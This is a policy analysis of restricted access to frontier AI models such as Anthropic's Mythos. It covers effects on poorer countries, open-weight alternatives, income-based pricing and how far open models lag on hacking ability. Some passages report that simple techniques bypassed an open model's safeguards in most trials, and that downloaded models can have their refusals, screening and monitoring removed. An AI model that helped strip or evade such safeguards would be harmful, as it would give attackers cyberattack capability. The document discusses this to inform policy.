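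A firm's advantage can compound if better agents improve its service and attract more users, whose data it then uses to improve the agents further. Sharp and colleagues also described the opposite possibility, in which cheap agents let a start-up do work that used to need a large staff. Several studies have found that AI tools help less experienced workers most, but Sharp and colleagues doubted this would hold for agents that run whole workflows with little human input. They acknowledged that researchers had hardly begun to measure automated negotiation or large-scale delegation.

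Under the principle of comparative advantage, even a poor country can trade profitably by specialising in whatever it produces at the lowest relative cost. *The Algorithm Divide*, from the United Nations University (UNU), argued that this route to growth is collapsing and that developing nations risk being left behind forever. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* cites a more measured warning from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. That warning concerns AI as a whole, and restricted access is one of many possible causes of such a gap.

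The harm from delayed access depends on what people use AI for. In a contest, such as defending a network or bidding for a contract, a user needs a model at least as good as the opponent's. In teaching or medicine, a model that works is useful even if a better one exists elsewhere. The World Bank gives examples of such uses, which it calls "small AI". In Ghana, a maths tutor on WhatsApp produced a year's learning gains in eight months for five dollars per student. In India, an app that screens for tuberculosis by the sound of a cough has tested more than 120,000 patients.

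Today's restrictions are narrow, so an accountant or engineer in Lagos who uses Fable loses very little by not having Mythos. A lasting disadvantage is more plausible in drug research, where a laboratory with better tools can patent a discovery first, and in security, where a slow defender may lose data it can't get back.

### Leicht's three causes of scarcity

Leicht thought Mythos Preview was an early sign that access to frontier AI in general would become scarce and selective. Leicht's piece appeared shortly after OpenAI also limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to chosen defenders, which suggested that Anthropic's decision was not a one-off. Leicht gave three causes that reinforce one another.

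The first cause is security. Developers hold models back to prevent misuse, as well as theft and distillation. Leicht considered distillation the more pressing concern, because a developer can't recover its research costs if a rival copies the model within six months. Developers would therefore check customers more strictly even if nobody feared cyberattacks.

Leicht's second cause is a shortage of computing power. A software company can sell another licence at almost no extra cost, but an AI company needs more chips to serve more users. This weakens the bargaining position of a country that offers only a large market. Leicht also expected each new frontier model to cost more than the last, even as older abilities became cheap. Anthropic's prices per token for Mythos models have since fallen, though customers could still pay more if new models use many more tokens per task.

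The third cause is the US government, which Leicht expected to use control over access first for national security and then as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as those over trade. In June, the government showed it was willing to intervene when it issued the order that led Anthropic to cut off all its customers.

Leicht pictured each new model being released in stages. American security agencies would get it first, followed by trusted defenders, mostly American firms, and then by firms that had passed strict checks. Everyone else would use it through a chatbot or another limited product, and would get practically unlimited access only once the next model was going through the same stages. A poor country would eventually get each model, but it would always be a generation behind.

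This is a forecast, and events have supported only some of it. Fable 5 went on general sale with direct API access within weeks, while the cyber and biology abilities stayed restricted. Leicht proposed ways to reduce the scarcity. Governments could strengthen defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, so that developers have less reason to hold models back, and companies could build more data centres. Countries outside the United States could offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier access, and could turn off the power if the company broke its promise.

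### Warning and a say in the rules

Some critics care more about who decides how dangerous Mythos is than about using it. The Indonesian analyst Tuhu Nugraha argued in *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (Modern Diplomacy, April 2026) that the Global South faces two asymmetries. The first is in preparedness, because a few institutions test new models early while other countries have less information and less time. The second is in representation, because poorer countries take part mainly as users and markets and have little influence over what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable. Nugraha wrote that these countries could bear the consequences early because their public institutions and digital systems are less resilient.

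Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and 7% came from Latin America and Africa, which have about a quarter of the world's people. The count shows who writes these documents, which is only a rough guide to who influences AI companies. The European Commission, for example, has written many rules but still had to negotiate for access to Mythos.

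The evidence on preparedness comes mostly from how Anthropic and OpenAI handled their models in spring 2026. According to Chatham House, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. Most other decision-makers lacked the data, tools or contacts to prepare for a crisis. FinDev Gateway (2026), a site about financial services for poor people, reported that IMF member countries already wanted help with cybersecurity for their financial sectors, and that nobody yet knew what models like Mythos would mean for developing countries.

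A bank supervisor in Ghana would need testing to find out which local banks were exposed. Developers can reply that they can share warnings without sharing the model, and the supervisor could read the UK institute's published evaluation as easily as a counterpart in Germany could. But a general evaluation would not identify the exposed banks in Ghana. Nugraha therefore asked for limited testing partnerships and exercises in sectors such as finance, energy and telecommunications. Under this proposal, countries in the South would pool their findings through a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement", named after the group of states that stayed out of the Cold War blocs.

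Chatham House also favoured cooperation, and thought countries negotiating as a bloc could appeal to the companies' interest in winning trust and avoiding widespread disruption. Kenya already belongs to a loose network for sharing information about AI risks, though the network's members did not design it for political action. AIEONME, whose slogan was "a seat, not just access", wanted the access programmes to include defenders from the Global South. It also wanted a body in Latin America to evaluate frontier models, because the region had nothing like the British institute.

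Poorer countries have some bargaining power. ORF America's *Global AI* noted that the largest and fastest-growing groups of frontier AI users are in countries such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, but said these countries had hardly used this leverage. AIEONME suggested that lithium, used in the batteries that help power data centres, could be another source of leverage. The Argentine province of Jujuy produced about 67,000 tonnes in 2025, and AIEONME proposed that provinces like Jujuy negotiate for computing power as well as royalties. This works only if buyers can't easily turn to other suppliers, and AIEONME thought the case would be stronger if lithium prices recovered. Subsidies are a harder option. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* warned that indebted governments have little room in their budgets for costly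 AI industrial policies, and saw more promise in helping businesses adopt the technology.

### Open-weight models as a remedy

Many critics would rather have models that nobody can take away than be on an American company's list of approved users. In *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argued that the June order had shown other countries that the United States could withhold its models at will. An open-weight model cannot be withheld from people who have already downloaded it. They also need no vetting and can train the model further to suit a local language or task.

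Stimson noted that closed models are often more expensive and less adaptable to non-Western needs, and that many poorer countries were adopting Chinese open models instead. Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that African developers choose models on practical grounds of affordability, access and agency. *Openness in AI development*, written by Giandana Gigena for the digital rights group Access Now (2026), presented openness as a path to long-term independence and a way to give people more agency over AI.

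Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of what people build when they own their tools. A New Zealand broadcaster makes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market. East African farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price.

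Several of these advocates have an interest in the outcome. Mozilla develops open-source software, and the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) is by an employee of Reflection, an AI company. Their factual claims about price and ownership are still easy to check.

Some people who worry about concentration still don't want developers to publish everything. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski criticised a "permissioned frontier" where scientists can do leading work only by joining a few private companies. Rather than unconditional openness, Konwinski proposed a well-funded research commons with its own computing power and access to the strongest models. Stimson conceded that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview, but wanted governments to focus on repairing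 weak systems, since models with similar abilities would soon be widely available.

Open weights would solve only part of the problem. Open models trail the closed frontier by a few months, and early access to a hacking model matters most during those months. A country that downloads a model also gets no influence over how the developer built it. UNU's *Open-source AI and the choice before us* made this point about representation, noting that a few countries and institutions develop most leading systems, whether open or closed.

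### Attackers and hardware

An open release also gives the model to criminals, who can remove its safeguards. If developers published a Mythos-class model to help defenders in poor countries, those countries would also face more capable attackers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) concludes that AI hacking agents favour attackers in the short term, even if they spread good defensive practice in the long run. Attackers now need much less skill. The paper cites a case in which someone used an open-source program to run an autonomous attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance. The program was a harness, the software that connects a model to hacking tools, so the case shows the danger of freely available attack software more directly than that of open weights.

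Supporters of openness can answer that attackers will get these abilities anyway, and that weak countries need time and money to prepare. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations?* doubted that they could prepare quickly. Its author considered whether poorer governments might copy one or two effective measures, as most airports copied security procedures after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He or she could think of none that would be enough against the most catastrophic misuse. The dispute is partly about which abilities a model has. An open model that diagnoses cassava disease gives attackers almost nothing, but one that finds flaws in banking software could hurt the countries it was meant to help.

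The cost of running large open models also limits their benefits. Brookings cites a study of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for machine-learning competitions. Only 1% had graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) on their own premises, and another 4% paid to use them through the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online services with awkward limits. Sharp and colleagues concluded that neither open nor closed models are inherently fairer. Opening the weights removes one barrier, but users still need computing power and engineering skill, and richer users have more of both.

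Small models avoid much of this cost, but most people who want to use a large open model have to rent someone else's servers. They can choose between hosts, which compete on price, whereas a closed model's developer controls who may offer it. But these users still depend on the host's terms, and often on another country's laws.

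## High prices and income-based prices: what each does to access

Solaiman and colleagues thought that a model's high running costs partly protect against misuse. If so, cheaper access for poor countries reduces safety somewhat. If that protection is weak, developers could charge those countries less with little loss of safety.

### Whom a high price stops

A high price discourages some casual and high-volume misuse. A teenager who wants to try hacking for fun probably won't spend $100 on it, and people who send thousands of scam messages a day need each one to be cheap because so few recipients reply.

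Attackers who expect a large profit are much harder to deter with high prices. A ransomware gang that hopes to lock a hospital's files and collect $1 million to release them can easily afford a few hundred dollars for a model that finds a way in. Government hackers don't need to make a profit, and criminals who use a stolen account leave its owner with the bill. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected people who could make money from cyberattacks to try to get around the model's safeguards. In biology, it was concerned about "well-resourced malicious actors", who are the least likely to be put off by a price.

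Distillation is a harder case, because copying a model takes a great deal of its output. If a rival needed a billion tokens of answers to train its copy, they would have cost $125,000 at the April 2026 price of Mythos Preview and would cost $40,000 from Mythos 5.2. Either sum would deter a student, but it would be little to a company that would otherwise spend tens of millions of dollars on its own research. Anthropic therefore built Fable's safeguards to catch distillation attempts as well.

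Developers also charge high prices because they don't have enough computing capacity for everyone. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic gave API customers full access from the first day but included the model in monthly subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay extra to use it until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it again.

Developers also need to recover the cost of research, so they have to charge more than it costs to run the servers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices since 2020, estimates that a model that costs twice as much to train sells for about 35% more per token. Some of that increase may cover higher running costs, since models that are expensive to train are often larger.

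Vetting and price therefore exclude different people:

| Would-be user | Effect of a high price | Effect of vetting |
|---|---|---|
| A teenager experimenting with hacking | Usually enough to stop them | Stops them |
| A profitable ransomware gang | Very little | Stops them unless they steal or fake an identity |
| A hostile state | Almost none | Makes access harder, though spies can use front companies or steal the model |
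| The security team of a public hospital in a poor country | May stop them | Lets them in if they can meet the security requirements |

A price high enough to trouble the gang would be far more than the hospital could afford. Anthropic does not seem to rely on price in this way, since it cut the price of its restricted models twice in 2026 while keeping the vetting.

### What Mythos has cost

The price of Mythos fell 60% in June from the April level listed in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, and another 20% in November.

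A job in which the model reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million is enough to read a million lines of code once, at about ten tokens per line, and write out the reasoning, tests and repairs. In April, this job would have cost $375, with $250 for input (10 million tokens at $25 per million) and $125 for output.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
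|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | $25 | $125 | $375 |
| June | Mythos 5 | $10 | $50 | $150 |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $120 |

The next table compares the job with average incomes, using rounded World Bank figures for national income per person in 2024.

| Country | Average income per month | Days of income at the April price | Days of income at the November price |
|---|---|---|---|
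| United States | $7,000 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| India | $220 | 51 | 16 |
| Malawi | $50 | 225 | 72 |

The price cuts helped buyers everywhere by the same proportion, so the job still costs the average Malawian about 140 times as many days of income as it costs the average American. These averages exaggerate the problem for some buyers, because an organisation would normally pay the bill, and a software engineer in Bangalore earns far more than the average Indian.

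For an employer, the cost of hiring a person is a better comparison. An American security consultant may charge more than $120 an hour, so $120 for the model is cheap even if it saves only an afternoon's work. If an engineer in Malawi earns $600 a month, $120 pays for about four working days, so a Malawian employer has less reason to buy the model's help even when it has the money.

The bill also depends on how people use the model. An AI agent working on a large program rereads the same files many times, and developers charge less for text that a model has already processed. In September, Anthropic kept its base price at $10 and $50 but cut this rereading charge by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Rereading now costs $0.20 per million tokens on Fable 5.2. If nine-tenths of the input in the example were rereading, the job would cost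 about $50 instead of $120. Buyers who want faster responses can pay double for a "fast mode", which Anthropic also offers to vetted users of Mythos.

Many organisations in poor countries can afford a single job, but fewer can afford continuous use. A utility that ran the $120 job every day would pay $43,800 a year. Nilesh Jasani, an investor writing in Asia Times, estimated that a serious set-up for software agents costs $4,000 per developer per month in API tokens, and argued that this would cost a start-up in Jakarta or Lagos several times its whole payroll. Jasani called the result "token inequality" and thought that AI, unlike mobile phones or the internet, was becoming more expensive and more concentrated.

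Token prices have fallen, so they don't support the claim that AI is getting more expensive. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found that OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, while by early 2026 a comparable or better model cost $0.10, 600 times less. Jasani's argument is stronger for people who need the newest models. They use many more tokens than they did in 2020, because agents work for hours whereas chatbots gave a single answer, and their richer competitors can afford to run more agents at once.

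### Why a company might charge poor countries less

Price discrimination is economists' term for charging different buyers different prices for the same product. Despite the name, it can help the poorest buyers.

Suppose 100 people in a rich country would each pay up to $100 for an AI subscription, and 100 people in a poor country would each pay up to $15. Serving one person costs the company $5. If the company has to charge everyone the same price, it can either charge $100 and sell only in the rich country or charge $15 and sell in both.

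| Pricing | People served | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 everywhere | 100 | 100 × $95 = $9,500 |
| $15 everywhere | 200 | 200 × $10 = $2,000 |
| $100 in the rich country, $15 in the poor one | 200 | $9,500 + $1,000 = $10,500 |

With one price, the company charges $100, and nobody in the poor country subscribes. Adding a $15 price for the poor country earns the company $1,000 more and serves everyone. Rich buyers still pay $100, so they are not subsidising the others. People in the poor country gain very little at $15 because that is the most they are willing to pay. At $10, each would be $5 better off, and the company would still make $500 more than with one price.

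Charging two prices doesn't always widen access. Suppose the rich buyers would pay at most $20. The company would then choose a single price of $15, which earns $2,000, over one of $20, which earns $1,500. Everyone would already subscribe at $15, so if the company could set two prices, it would charge the rich country $5 more without gaining any subscribers.

Hal Varian generalised this in *Price Discrimination and Social Welfare* (1985), proving that price discrimination can raise total welfare, meaning the gains of all buyers plus the seller's profit, only if it increases the total amount sold. Selling more may not be enough, because charging different prices also means that some people get the product while others who would pay more for it go without. For example, someone in the rich country who would pay at most $60 goes without at a price of $100, while someone in the poor country who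 would pay at most $15 gets the subscription.

This measure treats a person's willingness to pay as the value of the product to them. A nurse in Malawi may offer $15 because that is all the nurse can spare, even if the subscription would do more good there than for the American who would pay $60. Anyone who cares about equity between countries will therefore consider this "misallocation" less harmful than the standard theory implies.

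Countries differ in income much more than the two groups in the second example. Malueg and Schwartz (1994), in *Parallel Imports, Demand Dispersion, and International Price Discrimination*, modelled a monopolist selling to many markets. A single world price distributed the product efficiently among the markets that bought it, but when demand varied widely, it left too many markets with nothing. Separate prices then did better for the world as a whole. A mixed system, with different prices for different groups of countries but one price within each group, also did significantly better than a single world price. An AI developer could similarly set one price for each of the World Bank's four income groups.

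A frontier API seems to fit the conditions for this argument well, because incomes differ enormously between countries and a developer that sells mostly to American and European companies will set its price for them. But poor countries also have rich buyers. A large Indian software exporter competes for the same contracts as firms in California and can pay the same token price. A discount for the whole country would also go to that exporter, which doesn't need it. This is a reason to aim discounts at schools, public services and small firms.

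### Resale and scarce capacity

Charging two prices works only if the company can keep the markets apart. In the first example, each rich buyer who manages to subscribe at the poor-country price of $15 lowers the company's profit on that buyer by $85, from $95 to $10. The company gains $1,000 from serving the poor country. If 12 of the 100 rich buyers get the lower price, the company loses $1,020 on them and would have made more by not serving the poor country at all.

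"Parallel imports" are goods that unauthorised traders bring in from a cheaper country. Consumers in rich countries often welcome them because they undercut high local prices, but they can hurt buyers in the poorer country. Roy and Saggi (2011), in *Equilibrium parallel import policies and international market structure*, modelled two competing firms in a rich "North" and a poor "South". When demand in the two regions differed enough, the North's government banned parallel imports so that its firm would be willing to sell in the South. This was the South's preferred outcome, even though it let the firm charge different prices in the two regions.

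API access is easy to resell. A trader in a country with low API prices could open an account, accept requests from customers in New York, and pass the model's answers back in a fraction of a second. The model's developer can check where a customer's bank card and internet connection come from, but these checks are not enough to decide who should get the discount, because much cross-border use is legitimate. A company in Nairobi may build a translation app on a discounted API and sell it mainly in London. The developer would then be subsidising London users, and British competitors would complain that they paid more for the same tokens.

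Personal subscriptions are easier to control. Each has usage limits and belongs to one account, so a reseller can't serve thousands of customers from one subscription. When OpenAI gave Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, it required them to be physically in India and provide a payment method, and it limited the offer to one claim per account, according to CIOL's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Go Free for 12 Months in India Starts Today*. Some people probably got around these rules, but OpenAI lost at most the price of a cheap plan each time.

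A shortage of computing capacity is a more basic obstacle. Suppose the company in the example can serve only 100 people. It earns $95 from each rich customer and $10 from each poor one, so it loses $85 for every place it gives to the poor country. It will sell all 100 places in the rich country even if resale is impossible. With room for 150 people, it would sell the other 50 places in the poor country at $15, but those buyers would be the first to lose access if demand in the rich country rose.

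Leicht argued that if capacity stays tight, access to frontier models in general will go to whoever can turn the tokens into the most revenue, and he did not expect that to include governments unused to million-dollar AI subscriptions. A developer might still offer poor countries a discount on capacity that would otherwise sit idle. For example, servers that American offices use heavily during the day have more room at night, when it is daytime in India. Such a discount would not help much with agents that run around the clock.

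### What happened with medicines

For decades, drug companies have charged poor countries less for some products, so medicines provide evidence of how well income-based prices work. Like an AI model, a new drug costs a lot to develop and relatively little to supply to one more person.

Patricia Danzon and Adrian Towse (2003) made the economic case for charging countries different prices in *Differential Pricing for Pharmaceuticals*. Research on a drug serves patients everywhere, so no single country is responsible for its cost. Charging every country only what the pills cost to make would leave the research unfunded, while charging them all the same higher price would leave many poor patients without the drug. Danzon and Towse argued that the countries most sensitive to price should contribute least to research. Because those countries tend to be the poorest, they thought this would usually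 be fair as well as efficient.

Danzon and Towse saw two threats to income-based drug prices. Traders can buy drugs where they are cheap and sell them where they are expensive, and governments in rich countries can look up what poorer countries pay and demand the same price. Either threat gives a company a reason to refuse discounts. Danzon and Towse suggested confidential rebates. The company sells to wholesalers at the same price everywhere, then privately refunds part of the money to the buyer in the poorer country. Traders then have no cheap drugs to buy, and other governments don't learn the real price.

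AI developers could easily copy this, because they already give chosen customers usage credits without changing their listed prices. The drawback is that the discounts are secret, so Ghana's response team wouldn't know what discount a similar team in Vietnam received and couldn't ask for the same one.

Danzon and Towse acknowledged that lower prices for poor countries would not pay for research on diseases that hardly exist in rich ones. Drugs for those diseases need subsidies. Similarly, a discount on an AI model that handles Amharic badly gives the developer little reason to improve its Amharic.

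Critics of tiered pricing have argued that competition works better. In *A Win-Win Solution?* (2011), Suerie Moon and three co-authors examined price changes for HIV drugs, malaria treatments, drugs for resistant tuberculosis, a treatment for the parasitic disease visceral leishmaniasis, and pneumococcal vaccines. They concluded that tiered pricing was worse than competition at achieving the lowest price a manufacturer could sustain. In the best-known case, a year of HIV treatment from the original manufacturers cost more than $10,000 per patient in 2000. Competition from Indian generic manufacturers brought the price below $100 within about a decade.

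Moon's team also objected that companies often drew arbitrary lines between countries, and that middle-income countries could end up paying very high prices despite having many poor patients. They also objected that the seller decided who got a discount and how large it was. They wanted governments to consider paying for research separately, so that many manufacturers could compete to make the drug. They accepted tiered pricing as a stopgap where the market was very small or too few manufacturers could make the product.

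Competition has helped buyers of ordinary AI models. *Position* (2026) compared American and Chinese companies' list prices in April 2026 and found that the American companies charged roughly 3 to 30 times as much for output, though it did not adjust for quality. A school in Kenya that wants an AI maths tutor can choose among many suppliers and will probably gain more from competition among them than from one company's discount.

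The argument is much weaker for a restricted model. A generic manufacturer can work from a drug's published formula, and a government can issue a compulsory licence that lets it do so before the patent runs out. A developer keeps its model's weights secret, so there is no published equivalent to license. Distillation could produce an imitation, but for a hacking model the restriction is meant to prevent this. For a few months after a new model appears, a defender may have only one or two suppliers, which is close to the situation in which Moon's team thought tiered prices could be useful.

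### What AI companies charge in poorer countries

The clearest discounts are on chatbot subscriptions, especially in India. ChatGPT Go costs ₹399 a month there, about 2% of the average Indian's monthly income, while the American price is about 0.1% of the average American's. The Indian plan is cheaper in dollars but much harder for most people to afford. OpenAI says it localises the price of Go "in some markets", without explaining how it chooses those markets or sets the prices.

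Go also offers less than the more expensive plans. When OpenAI launched it worldwide in January 2026, subscribers got ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as free users, all with GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model. They needed the $20 Plus plan for the version that reasons at greater length and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI also announced that it would test ads on the free and Go plans in the United States. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* (2026) reported that the company had extended them to adults in India. The more expensive plans remain free of ads.

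Temporary free offers have been even more generous. OpenAI offered a free year of Go in India as part of an effort to win a market of 1.4 billion people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025). Google gave customers of Reliance Jio, a large Indian phone company, 18 months of its AI Pro plan, worth ₹35,100, or ₹1,950 a month, according to Bordoloi's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft* (2025). The search company Perplexity offered its Pro plan free through Airtel, another phone company.

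These offers give people access while they last, but companies have commercial reasons to make them. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the Indian digital policy site MediaNama, said in an article carried by Scroll.in that Perplexity wanted to gain users quickly, stay in the competition and raise more money. An earlier offer in India, Facebook's Free Basics, gave people free access to a selection of websites until the telecoms regulator banned that kind of pricing in 2016 because it favoured some websites over others.

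The first free years of ChatGPT Go began to run out on 4 November 2026, according to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* that OpenAI was offering selected users who tried to cancel three months at ₹99 each, instead of the usual ₹399 a month. The offer could appear after they said in a survey that the price was a problem and that they planned to use Google's Gemini instead. This price discrimination between individuals rewards people for threatening to leave, while an equally poor subscriber who doesn't try to cancel pays about four times as much.

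None of this reduces what an Indian developer pays to build software on OpenAI's models. When the free year began, NDTV reported that Go did not include the API, which OpenAI charged for separately. A student can therefore get help with an essay at an Indian price, while a start-up building a tutoring app for thousands of students has to pay the full token price.

Companies usually charge all API customers a fixed price per token, as *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) describes. No major developer appears to adjust this price to a country's income. Anthropic lists only one location-based price difference for Fable 5.2, a 10% surcharge for customers who need their requests processed in the United States.

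A uniform dollar price can also rise for local buyers when the developer hasn't changed it. *The African Language Tax* (2026) points out that most frontier APIs charge in US dollars, so African developers pay more whenever their currency weakens. If the Nigerian naira lost a third of its value against the dollar, the $120 job would cost 50% more in naira. This increase adds to the cost of the extra tokens that many African languages need. OpenAI's rupee price for ChatGPT Go protects Indian subscribers from such swings unless the company changes it.

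Restricted models have no income-based prices either. Anthropic lists the same price for every organisation that passes its checks for Mythos 5.2. Its credits for Project Glasswing members and OpenAI's free places for biologists at American universities reduce what some users pay, but neither company chose the recipients based on their countries' income.

Yet a restricted model should be one of the easier products to sell at different prices. The developer already knows who each customer is, what work it does and how many people will use the account, and it can withdraw access from anyone who resells. A national response team in Malawi would not be competing with Microsoft for customers. If the team paid a tenth of the November price, its daily job would cost $4,380 a year instead of $43,800. When capacity is short, the developer would lose the difference between what the team pays and what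 another customer would have paid for the same tokens, which is at most about $39,000 a year for one small team. The credits Anthropic set aside for Project Glasswing, up to $100 million, would cover a year of that loss for more than 2,500 such teams.

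## How long a restriction keeps a capability out of dangerous hands

A national response team in Malawi needs access to Mythos, whatever the price, only until someone offers the same ability without restriction. Once a comparable open-weight model is released, both the team and the criminals it defends against can download it. The restriction can therefore protect people, and exclude teams like this one, for no longer than the time between the two releases.

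### What the restriction withheld

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on both skills in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a clear jump in building exploits but not in finding flaws.

Epoch AI measured exploit building with the Cyber-ECI, an index that combines about fifteen tests. Some tests give the model a description of a real flaw and score how far it gets towards running its own code on the target. Others put the model in a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and count the attack steps it completes. The best scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from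 the same spring, was two to three months ahead.

Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thought they had been misled by results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and by older tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more high-severity and critical flaws than the 2025 baseline in April, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic's partners also had its usage credits to spend on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, but the maintainers had reportedly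 already used several other AI scanners.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Defenders without Mythos could therefore still search their code with generally available models, so they lost less than one might infer from the thousands of flaws Anthropic found. But they had to check the results with less help, which is hardest for small teams.

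### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in general ability using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day that a publicly sold closed model had scored at least as well.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at release. Among older models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

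This method can understate the lead of restricted models because it counts only closed models that anyone could buy. Ergo's 175-day lag is measured from the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June, but vetted organisations had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April. If Mythos Preview could have matched Ergo's score, the lag was nearly eight months.

Open models are further behind in hacking. On Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Lee and Barry 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in July using its own tests. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).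 Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The estimated lag between open and closed models also depends on the test. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives the average lag in general ability since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that used 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may make some open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

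### Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many rivals would have Mythos-class models in 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The first serious candidate, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, arrived sooner. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

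By 29 September, Anthropic thought its prediction had started to come true. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". This was less than four months after the prediction and less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

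Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its rival's model is dangerous. Other testers agreed that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable for an open model, but they did not agree that it had caught up with the frontier. The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best recorded result for an open model, but it trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). By then, the leading models included some newer than Mythos Preview.

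The evidence for Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger because a government tester compared the model directly with a restricted one. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than earlier ones. Neither completed the hardest range. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted users on 9 June, and just under five months later anyone could download a comparable model.

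Mythos Preview, which was slightly weaker than Mythos 5, kept its lead for about five months if GLM-5.3 counts as its equal, or about seven if only Kimi K3.1 Pro does. The first open rivals arrived somewhat sooner than Anthropic had forecast. The forecast may still prove right about "many" companies, since the clearest evidence so far concerns two.

### Open releases that limit misuse

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before it published the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

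Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considered it unusual for a company to describe so frankly how it had measured and reduced its model's ability to write exploits. Removing training material has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because people who download the model can strip out its refusals fairly easily but have to teach it any skill it never learned.

However, Moonshot removed only some of the model's hacking ability. The finished model was still more than twice as successful as its predecessor on that test, and AISI compared this reduced version with Mythos 5. Moonshot showed that an open developer can give up some of this ability for safety, but its model still reached the level that Anthropic was restricting.

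Z.ai used differential access on a small scale, giving selected partners GLM-5.3 first and holding back its weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. The partners' head start was much shorter than the one Anthropic gave Project Glasswing, so they had far less time for repairs. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work. Someone who runs the model on their own servers can leave out the screening and monitoring. Z.ai also presented the launch as a challenge to Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools for defence.

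### Access without approval

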